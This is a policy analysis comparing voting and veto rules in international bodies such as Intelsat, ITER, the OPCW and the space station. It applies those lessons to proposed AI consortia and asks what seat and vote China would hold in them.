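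Members block more selectively when they need the rest of the body's work. China and Russia want CCAMLR to keep authorising fishing, and China benefits from controls that keep nuclear technology from spreading, so both have something to lose if other members retaliate. But the majority can be constrained in the same way, as in the case of the *Palmer*, where the other members also needed Russia's consent.

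Holdouts cooperated when the other members could offer a partial concession, such as a fishing zone or a shorter term, and when the last holdout had no allies left and was hearing from foreign ministers as well as delegates. Agreement over the Ross Sea took five years, which would be too long for an AI consortium that had to decide within weeks whether a new system was safe.

The damage a veto did also depended on what happened when members could not agree. Russia could close the North Korea panel because the panel's mandate needed renewal every year, and the United States could empty the Appellate Body because judges' terms run out. Sanctions and catch limits with no end date survived the same disputes. A rival therefore has the most power over a body's staffing, budget and temporary rules, which its founders may regard as routine when they write the charter.

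Substitutes worked best where willing governments could act without the others, as with appeals between members of the trade arrangement. They worked less well for diamonds, because traders elsewhere could still buy what the G7 refused, and nobody has found one for the Antarctic reserves. Controls on chipmaking equipment resemble the trade arrangement because they need only a few allied countries. Limits on how China develops its own AI would be more like the reserves, since no coalition could apply them without China's cooperation.

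## Which voting rules let rivals share an institution without giving each a veto?

Rivals can share an institution without each being able to block every decision, but founders usually keep some vetoes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) comes closest to having none. Its members vote when they cannot agree, and in 2018 they outvoted Russia and China on a matter both cared about. The fusion project ITER and the International Space Station keep vetoes for the most political decisions and settle many others without one. Intelsat, the first global satellite consortium, gave members votes in proportion to their investment, which left only the United States with a veto.

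### Intelsat: votes in proportion to money

The United States and 18 mostly Western partners planned Intelsat in 1964 as a single commercial network of communications satellites. Its founding text, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave each member votes equal to its quota, the fixed percentage of the costs it paid. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, held 61 of the 100 votes and managed the system. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.

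The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If members could not agree, a simple majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, among them budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5, which put the threshold at 73.5. If the committee had not settled certain urgent matters within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 and the threshold to 69.5.

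| Coalition | Votes | Major decision (73.5 needed) | Urgent matter after 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
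| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails | Fails |

No other member could block a major decision by itself. Blocking one took more than 26.5 votes, and therefore at least five members, such as Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Australia. The western European countries had 30.5 votes together, so they could block a decision if they stayed united. On urgent matters they could only delay it, because after 60 days the United States could outvote all of them with the help of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could not stop a meeting by staying away, because the quorum was also 69.5 votes.

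These sums assume that every small member was represented on the committee, but a member with a quota below 1.5 had to join with others to get a seat. Countries that joined later could take up to 17 per cent of the quotas, which would have reduced the American share to about 50.6 per cent, still a majority.

Weighted voting therefore removed most vetoes by concentrating power in the largest investor. The partners, mostly American allies, accepted this. The Soviet Union stayed outside and later set up a rival network, so Intelsat's early years do not show whether a hostile power would accept such a small share of the votes.

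### ITER: unanimity for some decisions only

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, includes rivals. Its members are the European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) lists 26 powers of the governing council. Twelve require unanimity, and for the other 14 the members seek consensus and hold a weighted vote if they can't reach it.

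| Unanimity required | Weighted vote if consensus fails |
|---|---|
| Choosing the director-general | Appointing other senior staff |
| Total budget for each phase | Annual budget |
| How members share the costs | Annual accounts |
| Admitting members and proposing amendments | Additional technical documents |
| Proposing items for export control lists | Rules on intellectual property |

Dividing the budget in this way gives members fewer chances to use a veto. The UN's North Korea panel needed its mandate renewed every year, and a veto ended it. A member of ITER can veto the total budget for a phase, but once it has agreed to the total, it cannot hold up the yearly spending. If costs exceed the agreed limits, the council must agree unanimously to raise the total, so every member has a veto again.

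Each member's voting weight reflects its contribution. Europe pays almost half of the construction costs and the other six members pay equal shares, according to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*. If votes were strictly proportional to contributions, China, Russia and the United States would each have about 9 per cent. China and Russia together could then block a weighted decision only if it needed more than about 82 per cent of the votes. The agreement leaves the exact weights and thresholds to the council's rules of procedure, which the members must adopt unanimously.

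As host, Europe also has its own veto over council decisions on safety and licensing, because ITER must obey French law in those areas.

### The OPCW: a vote when consensus fails

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined. Under the convention's *Article VIII*, the conference of all members should decide matters of substance by consensus. If it can't, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to find a compromise. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The 41-member Executive Council needs two-thirds of its whole membership, or 28 votes, so abstaining there has the same effect as voting no.

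In June 2018 the members used the conference's rule to get round a Russian veto in the UN Security Council. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW had blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Eleven governments then requested a special session of the OPCW conference. Britain, with 30 co-sponsors, proposed that the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

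OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that opponents tried to stop or weaken the proposal at each stage. Nine states, including Russia and China, voted against the agenda, but 98 voted for it. Five governments proposed amendments, none of which received more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their own draft in favour of one from Burundi. The conference then adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24. Russia, China, India, Iran and South Africa were among those voting against it. Burundi withdrew its draft.

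The result was less secure than it looks. Supporters had 77 per cent of the yes and no votes, but SIPRI's *Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament, 2018* also records 26 abstentions. If 18 of those governments had voted no, the proposal would have failed. It would also have failed under a rule that counted abstentions in the total, because 82 of 132 is 62 per cent. A rival without a veto can still block a proposal by persuading enough undecided members, so the treatment of abstentions matters nearly as much as the size of the majority required.

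The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gives the staff's new task no end date, so Russia cannot stop the investigations by refusing to renew them. The investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks near the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights.

Outvoting Russia and its supporters also made the organisation more divided. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* describes "high levels of institutional stress" in 2019, both in the Executive Council and at the annual conference. Even the budget for 2022 and 2023 went to a vote, which was 102 to 12 with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Russia stayed in the organisation even after it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in 2023.

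The majority of OPCW members could establish who was responsible but had less power to punish them. The OPCW can refer grave cases to the Security Council, where Russia still has a veto.

### The space station: one partner breaks the deadlock

The International Space Station combines parts from the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. The partners' space agencies run it through a joint board chaired by NASA, the American agency. NASA and RSA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), a memorandum between the American and Russian agencies, calls for the board to decide by consensus and lets the chair decide if the board can't do so in the time required. NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) sets the same rule for Europe. In ASK Magazine (2013), NASA justified having the final say on the grounds that it was the largest contributor and that an emergency could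 require quick, clear decisions.

NASA's power is limited, because a partner that disputes a decision can ask for consultations and need not carry out the decision on its own parts of the station until they end. If Russia objected to a new operating procedure, for example, NASA could adopt it in the American modules while Russia kept the old one in its own. Board decisions also cannot take away rights that the memoranda give to a partner, such as Russia's full use of its own laboratories.

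The chair cannot decide political issues, which the partners can settle only through consultation. The Russian memorandum gives two examples: use of the station by outsiders, and whether a proposed use is peaceful. Beyond these, the clause says only that NASA cannot decide issues that are "not primarily technical or programmatic". A partner might therefore try to stop a technical decision it dislikes by calling it political.

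The OPCW has a stricter rule for disputes over whether a question is procedural. It treats the question as one of substance unless a two-thirds majority decides otherwise. Neither side can get the easier voting rule just by calling the question procedural, and a single objector cannot prevent a vote on it.

The table brings the main rules together.

| Institution | What one member can block | How others can block the rest |
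|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | All collective decisions | One objection is enough |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Only the United States could block a decision alone | More than 26.5 votes against a major decision |
| ITER | The 12 matters that need unanimity; Europe can also block safety decisions | Enough weighted votes under the council's rules |
| OPCW | Amendments to the treaty | More than a third of the votes cast in the conference, or 14 of 41 members in the Executive Council |
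| Space station | Treaty amendments and use by outsiders; for a time, changes to its own modules | NASA can decide most technical matters |

### Updating technical lists

The OPCW can change a technical list without giving any one objector a veto. Its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, includes an annex of dangerous chemicals, which governments must declare and inspectors can check. An ordinary amendment to the treaty fails if a single state votes against it, but *Article XV* has a separate procedure for changing the list of chemicals and many other technical provisions.

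A government sends its proposal to the director-general, whose staff have 60 days to assess the consequences. The Executive Council then recommends adopting or rejecting the change. If no member objects within 90 days, that recommendation is final. If one does, the proposal goes to the next conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

Members first changed the list this way after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018 (official text reprinted by the Government of Canada, 2021), and Russia then submitted its own. The Executive Council recommended adopting the joint proposal but not Russia's. On 9 April 2019, Russia objected to the decision on the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the decision on Russia's (CBW Events, 2019).

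Russia's objection sent the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal to the OPCW's November conference, whereas in Wassenaar it would have stopped the proposal for that year. Burundi's objection sent Russia's proposal to the conference too. Russia revised its text in the meantime, and the United States and Britain responded favourably. The conference adopted both proposals. China Daily, citing the OPCW, described them as the first changes ever made to the annex. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged the compromise, because neither side could rely on an objection to block the other's proposal.

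The process took 13 months, no faster than a successful Wassenaar round, but one government could not have kept the chemicals off the list indefinitely. The staff provide an independent assessment, but the members make the final decision.

### Suspension, opt-outs and expiry dates

None of the four institutions has a general power to expel a member that obstructs it. Intelsat came closest, but its power covered only unpaid bills. A member that was three months late in paying lost its rights, and after three more months the committee could treat it as having withdrawn.

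The OPCW's treaty forbids depriving any state of its membership. This makes sense for an arms control body, because expelling a violator would also free it from inspections. Instead, a state that owes at least two years' contributions normally loses its vote, and the conference can suspend some rights of a state that breaks the treaty, as it did with Syria. Neither ITER's agreement nor the space station's contains an expulsion clause.

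An opt-out can make expulsion less necessary, because it lets a reluctant member stand aside while the others proceed. Intelsat's members could refuse to pay for anything beyond the original estimate of $200 million. The others could then cover the missing share, and the committee would adjust the quotas to match, so a member that opted out lost some of its votes. The space station's rule on a partner's own modules is a different, temporary kind of opt-out.

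Opt-outs work only if the other members can go ahead without the reluctant one. A satellite can still be useful if one country declines to pay for it, but a country that opts out of a ban on chemical weapons defeats the ban's purpose.

Expiry dates can help or hurt, depending on what happens when the time runs out. Intelsat's founders called their arrangements interim and required the committee to propose permanent ones by January 1969. The old rules stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, so a member that rejected the new terms could not shut the system down. The permanent treaty, the INTELSAT Agreement (1971), opened for signature in August 1971, later than planned. ITER's agreement ends 35 years after it took effect in 2007 unless the council unanimously extends it, so any member could force the project to close on schedule even if all the others wanted to continue.

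### The informal veto

The main objection to all these designs is that a powerful member does not need a formal veto. It can threaten to leave, or quietly withhold money or equipment, and the others may then avoid outvoting it. In that case the voting rule would matter only for members too weak to make such a threat.

A simple calculation shows when the threat should work. Suppose that a decision would bring the majority a gain of *G*, that losing the outvoted member would cost the majority *L*, and that the member would leave with probability *q*. The majority should go ahead only if

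*G* > *qL*

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 100, a risk of more than 10 per cent that the member will leave is enough to deter the majority. If the loss is only 20, the majority should go ahead unless it thinks that risk is at least 50 per cent.

Even a strong informal veto, which rests on a threat to leave, can be used less often than a formal one. Under a consensus rule, a member loses nothing by objecting, so it can object over small matters and as often as it likes. A member that left would lose whatever it gains from the institution, so its threat is believable mainly on issues that matter more to it than membership. A voting rule can therefore stop routine obstruction, even if it cannot protect the majority in a serious confrontation.

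The OPCW is the clearest case against the objection. Russia lost an important vote in 2018 and did not leave. Leaving would not have stopped the investigations, which the staff could conduct without Russia, and Russia would have lost its say in later decisions. Russia's contribution to the budget is modest because the OPCW divides its costs according to the UN scale. Russia's supporters could make the investigations harder but could not stop them. The majority did depend on Syria, which refused to let the investigators in, but the investigators could use other evidence.

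The space station supports the objection. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reprints the treaty, which makes American and Russian parts the foundation of the station and lets any partner leave with a year's notice. In July 2022 the head of the Russian space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but the following spring Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028. NASA relied on Russian engines to help keep the station in orbit, and the Russian modules drew electricity from the American side. A break would have hurt both countries, and NASA could not have used its casting vote to replace the engines. This mutual dependence probably did more than the voting rule to keep the partnership going.

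ITER's founders tried to make leaving difficult. No member could withdraw during the first ten years, and Europe, as host, can never withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction. But members supply much of their contribution as components, so a government could delay the project without withdrawing by holding one back. The agreement provides no court that could order delivery, because binding dispute settlement requires the parties' consent. The risk is smaller when the other members can adapt. The United States left an earlier stage of the project in the late 1990s, and the remaining partners continued with a cheaper design until it returned in 2003.

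The United States had both a formal and an informal veto in Intelsat. It provided the manager and most of the money, so the others could hardly have built the system without it, and giving it fewer votes would have done little to reduce its power. A smaller member could leave after three months' notice, but it had to pay its share of future costs under existing contracts, and the others could divide up its quota.

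The objection therefore holds for members that supply something the others cannot replace, but it is much weaker where the staff or the remaining members can carry on. Founders can reduce an informal veto by arranging replacements in advance. The space station treaty does this for Canada. If Canada withdraws, it must give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep using the Canadian equipment, and the two countries must negotiate compensation. The treaty imposes no such duty on Russia.

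## What would China's seat and vote be in the proposed AI consortia?

China would have a veto under some proposals and no vote under others. It would have the most power in agreements to limit AI development, which would fail without its compliance, and the least in joint projects to build advanced AI, which the United States or its allies could run without it. No government had founded such a consortium by January 2026, when the latest of these proposals appeared.

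Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early version of such a consortium in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Some existing initiatives have similar names but a different purpose. For example, partners in the ICAIN network, sometimes known as a "CERN for AI", pool computing power, data and talent, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

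The table compares five designs from 2025 and 2026.

| Design | Purpose | China's place | Who decides | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Halt development until it is safe | One of two founding council members | Both council members together | Existing limits stay |
| Rules enforced by chips | Make AI chips obey agreed rules | Probably one of the approvers | All approvers, or a set number of them | Old rules continue for a time, then chips lock or revert to basic rules |
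| "Intelsat for AGI" | Build AGI jointly | May buy shares, but is not a founder | The US alone on most matters; two-thirds on major ones | Major proposals fail |
| American-led allied project | Build advanced AI with allies | None | The US government, after consulting allies | The US government decides |
| "CERN for AI" | Build trustworthy AI in Europe | No vote | Full members on strategy; managers on daily work | Existing strategy continues |

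### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The proposal that gives China the most power is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They believe nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and want governments to stop progress towards it, possibly for decades.

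Any country could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would govern it. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council, which could later add members or invite other governments to join its debates. Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that fewer states would have to agree to each change, but this helps only so much because the two founding members are rivals.

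The draft limits training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, by the number of floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, they use. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower limit.

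Every council decision needs consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. A single member could therefore block nearly everything the coalition does.

| Decision | Result if China or the United States objects | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a run above 10²⁴ operations | The run remains illegal | Those who want limits |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The run cannot start | Those who want limits |
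| Lower the limits permanently | The old limits return after 30 days at most | Developers |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | No inspection takes place | The suspected cheat |
| Appoint a director-general or adopt a budget | The post or budget is not filled or approved | Those who want a weak body |

Under this proposal, the main default in a deadlock is that large training runs stay banned, whereas a deadlock in Wassenaar leaves new technology uncontrolled. Governments would also still have to keep their larger groups of AI chips in declared facilities and allow monitoring there. A country that wanted to slow AI development could therefore achieve that by doing nothing.

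That protection could weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that once required 27 times as much computing. The treaty tries to prevent this by banning research into better training methods, but that ban is harder to verify than the number of chips. If the ban failed, the coalition would have to lower its limits, and either council member could block the change.

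The director-general, who heads the technical body, could lower a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. This emergency power would give the two governments time to negotiate, but it would not overcome a lasting objection.

The veto over inspections is a more serious weakness. A government that suspected China of running a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, but China could use its council seat to veto it. The United States could likewise block an inspection of an American site. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. China could therefore block an official finding more easily than it could hide a violation from the United States.

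The technical body's staff can order a pause if a model under training shows worrying abilities. Read literally, the draft also lets either council member veto that order, including the government whose developers are training the model.

The founders would also give each rival member power over staffing and money, and such power proved damaging in the WTO and the UN's North Korea panel. The director-general serves for four years, so the post would come up for a decision less often than the panel's mandate, which needed renewal every year. But the article on the council provides for no acting head or automatic budget, though both would be simple to add.

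Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The treaty would require the United States to give up its technological lead, and the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors. They suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

### Rules that chips enforce

Treaty limits depend on governments obeying them. In *Part III* of a series on the subject, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine an alternative, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, in which the chips would enforce the rules. Each AI chip would contain a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could either prove to outsiders what the chip had done or stop it from breaking the rules.

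Somebody has to be able to change the rules as AI develops. In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers, each with a secret digital key, and chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them. China would be an obvious candidate for this group, since an agreement between the main AI powers would make little sense without it.

Aarne and Petrie defend this veto mainly as a protection against abuse. If a majority could rewrite the rules, it could slow down a type of chip that one rival relied on, or threaten to do so unless that rival shared its technology. A state that feared this would refuse to use the chips. The drawback is that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become, because it can reject any new restriction.

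The rules also expire, for example after three months, so nobody can avoid an update by never installing it. Expiry creates a second, more dangerous veto, because every chip would lock down if the approvers could not agree on new rules. One government could then threaten to shut down the industry. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips might welcome a lockdown, because only its rivals' chips would stop.

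Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. That number is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. If many were required, a few governments could again threaten a shutdown by refusing to sign. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could do this.

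Another arrangement would replace unanimity with *k*-of-*n* voting, in which new rules need *k* votes out of *n*. A state can then block a change alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, for example, a state needs four votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes, which would in effect restore their vetoes.

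They also consider accepting the stronger veto, which can stop the whole industry. They argue that advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, so its development should perhaps need the consent of all the major powers. The argument is more convincing if a deadlock stops only research on new models, because hospitals and companies could then keep using existing ones while governments negotiated.

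A baseline ruleset would make that possible. When the current rules expired, each chip would revert to a permanent set of basic permissions instead of locking. It could always run small computations, and perhaps models that the approvers had already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. A state might accept being outvoted with this fallback, but they doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of advanced research indefinitely. They also expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

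All these voting rules matter only while no approver finds it worthwhile to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice between two rivals. Cooperation is stable if

*W* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning an AI race compared with continued cooperation, *r* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first to cheat wins. Losing the race is worth nothing in the model, the same as catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating pays only if the cheat has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning.

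Chips that enforce rules could raise that chance, because the victim's chips would stay locked while the cheat's ran freely. If *p* rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the left side would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and cheating would be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie therefore think chips that only prove what they have done would probably support a more stable agreement. With such chips, changing what is permitted would not require a vote on new firmware, but the governments would still have to agree on what to prohibit.

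### Projects led by the United States or Europe

Proposals for building AI together give China much less power. The one that comes closest to including it is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes adapting Intelsat's weighted voting to a project that would develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

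Forethought does not propose China as a founder, because it assumes Washington would refuse, but China could join later by buying shares. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but any companies that did so would have no vote.

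A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. In the table, all shares are assumed to carry votes, and the eight smaller founders are assumed to have equal stakes.

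| Coalition on a major decision | Share of votes | Reaches two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Yes, just |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | No |
| The same eight, and China with a 5% stake | 70.1% | Yes |
| Everyone except China, if China held 23% | 77% | Yes |

China could not block a major decision alone even if it bought every share on offer. It could still have some influence, because the founders barely reach two-thirds of the vote. If Germany opposed a deployment, for example, the United States would need a few more votes and might offer China something in return for them. China could also join some of the smaller founders to block a decision.

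The shares without votes could let the United States meet the two-thirds rule on its own, a problem the plan does not resolve. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. Only the founders' separate vote would then restrain it, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits that vote.

Founders would have other safeguards that China would lack. Their leaders would have access to switches to shut down the project's data centres, and the model weights would be encrypted so that using them required the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI had been built.

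The small role for other countries is deliberate. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving them influence over only a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of a joint project while making it easier for Washington to accept. Forethought describes the work as unfinished, and the author expects many details to be wrong.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025, dated September 2024), Belfield proposes a partnership between AI companies, the United States and its democratic allies. He considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks all three risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that Washington would consult its allies and then decide. The allies could influence the decision mainly by threatening to withdraw money, chips or researchers.

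Belfield thinks the partnership would be unlikely to invite adversaries to join. Instead, it could show them edited versions of its risk assessments and safety tests to reassure them that it was not preparing a surprise attack. China would then get some information about the project but have no say in it. This would avoid a formal veto, but the reassurance would work only if China believed evidence selected by its rivals.

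The main European proposal also leaves China without a vote. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI research institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It would have a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, and its first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

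The plan published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has two kinds of membership. Full members could vote and use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work. China would be unlikely to qualify for full membership, which the think tank wants to limit to trusted allies. It might not qualify even for partial membership if the founders required a commitment to democracy and human rights.

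Strategic decisions could require separate supermajorities of the full members and the founders, at a level the founders would negotiate. Managers would run the daily work without asking governments. The institution could also suspend a member's vote or expel the member for serious misconduct, including deliberate obstruction. The plan cites Russia's veto at the UN as an example of what happens without such rules, and the Wassenaar Arrangement also lacks them.

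A related proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), argues for a joint effort by countries other than the United States and China. A summary on the OECD's AI website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, presents this as a way to avoid depending on American or Chinese systems.

### One training run under three designs

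Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, and China objects because it fears the military consequences.

Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, the training run would be 2,000 times the legal maximum. The company would need either a higher limit or a special exemption from the technical body, and China could veto both. If it did, the company could not legally train the model in any member country. The director-general's emergency power would not help, because it exists for security risks and a change made under it lasts only 30 days, while the largest runs take months.

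If chips enforce the rules, China's power to block a change would depend on how many approvers must sign it. Suppose there are five approvers, including China and the United States, and the current rules limit runs to 10²⁷ operations for the next three months. If all five must sign a change, China can keep the limit in place by refusing. When the rules expire, any three approvers can extend them, so China cannot shut down the chips alone. If a change needs only four signatures, the other four approvers can raise the limit and allow a larger run.

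Under the Intelsat-style plan, members need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. Approval is not listed as a major decision, so the American majority could grant it over China's objection. The company training the model would still have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. China could object again when members voted on deployment, but even with a 23 per cent stake it would need allies holding more than another 10 per cent to block it.

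| Design | What happens to the run | What China could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | It remains illegal | Keep objecting, at no cost under the voting rules |
| Chips, all five approvers needed | The chips refuse to carry it out | Seek two allies to block an extension of the rules |
| Chips, four of five needed | It goes ahead if the other four agree | Leave the agreement or try to bypass its own chips' controls |
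| Intelsat-style plan | It goes ahead if the United States wants it | Seek allies to block deployment |

Under the Intelsat-style plan, though, if a Chinese company wanted to train a model of the same size, the United States could refuse permission with its own votes. China would have promised to stay below the limit without gaining any power to hold American companies to it. If China broke the promise, members with two-thirds of the votes could declare it no longer in good standing, and members would stop trading in AI with it. China might accept these terms if it expected to lose the race anyway, but they would offer it little if it thought it could catch up.

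Under the draft agreement, if the limit were lowered after a dangerous discovery, China could object and restore the old limit after 30 days. It could also block stricter chip rules if all the approvers had to sign them, but the old rules would soon expire. Three of the five approvers could refuse to extend the old rules unless China accepted the lower limit. They would have more leverage than under the draft agreement, where the old limits don't expire, but they would have to be willing to let their own chips lock down too.

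## Would admitting China to an AI consortium trade provocation for a veto?

Admitting China would only partly trade provocation for a veto. The veto would let China block decisions, though a well-written charter can limit this. It is less certain that a seat would discourage China from building a rival bloc, because China has usually built its own version of a technology whether or not it had a place in the international project. Admission makes most sense in a body that restrains AI development, which cannot work without China, and least sense in one that builds advanced AI.

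### Does exclusion produce rival institutions?

In November 1971, the Soviet Union and eight other communist countries founded Intersputnik, a satellite communications organisation that gave each member one vote. The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat instead, which was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union. But it objected to American control of Intelsat and to a system in which votes depended on investment and expected traffic. It would have had few votes because it had little international traffic.

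Offering a weak seat may therefore be no better than exclusion at preventing a rival from forming. This is a problem for the Intelsat-style plan for AI, under which China could buy shares but never block a major decision alone.

The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build satellites. It launched its first communications satellite in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's first, and needed coverage of its far north, which satellites above the equator serve poorly. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat, and the Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991. Having two satellite networks mostly led to some duplicated spending, but competition between two programmes to build advanced AI could push both to take risks.

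China's space station is a clearer case of exclusion. China was never a partner in the International Space Station, and in 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval. China finished its own station, Tiangong, in late 2022. Exclusion may have made the project more urgent, but it did not start it. The Chinese government adopted a plan for human spaceflight, with a station as the last stage, in 1992, six years before the treaty on the international station. It approved Tiangong in 2010, a year before the congressional ban.

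Excluding a country does not always lead it to found a rival regime. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, and when the members did not admit it, China did not set up a competing one.

### What is the World AI Cooperation Organization?

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. By mid-August, 38 countries had signed. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in early November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, while WAICO was still preparing for full operation.

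WAICO has three tasks, according to Chinese state television's report 央视新闻, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026): to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries, to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's role in governing AI. It is not a project to build advanced AI, and it does not limit anyone's AI development. According to the same report, members stay free to cooperate with others and accept no unnecessary limits on their own AI. WAICO's rules would therefore allow a member to join an AI consortium as well.

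Washington may not allow countries to belong to both the American and Chinese camps. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the American government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both. If two closed blocs form, American pressure will be part of the reason.

In the most systematic study of WAICO's purpose, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) describe it as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest the rules of old ones. They compared 15 AI agreements and organisations, scoring each on its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. Of the bodies open to every state,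 they placed only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative firmly on the sovereignty and development side.

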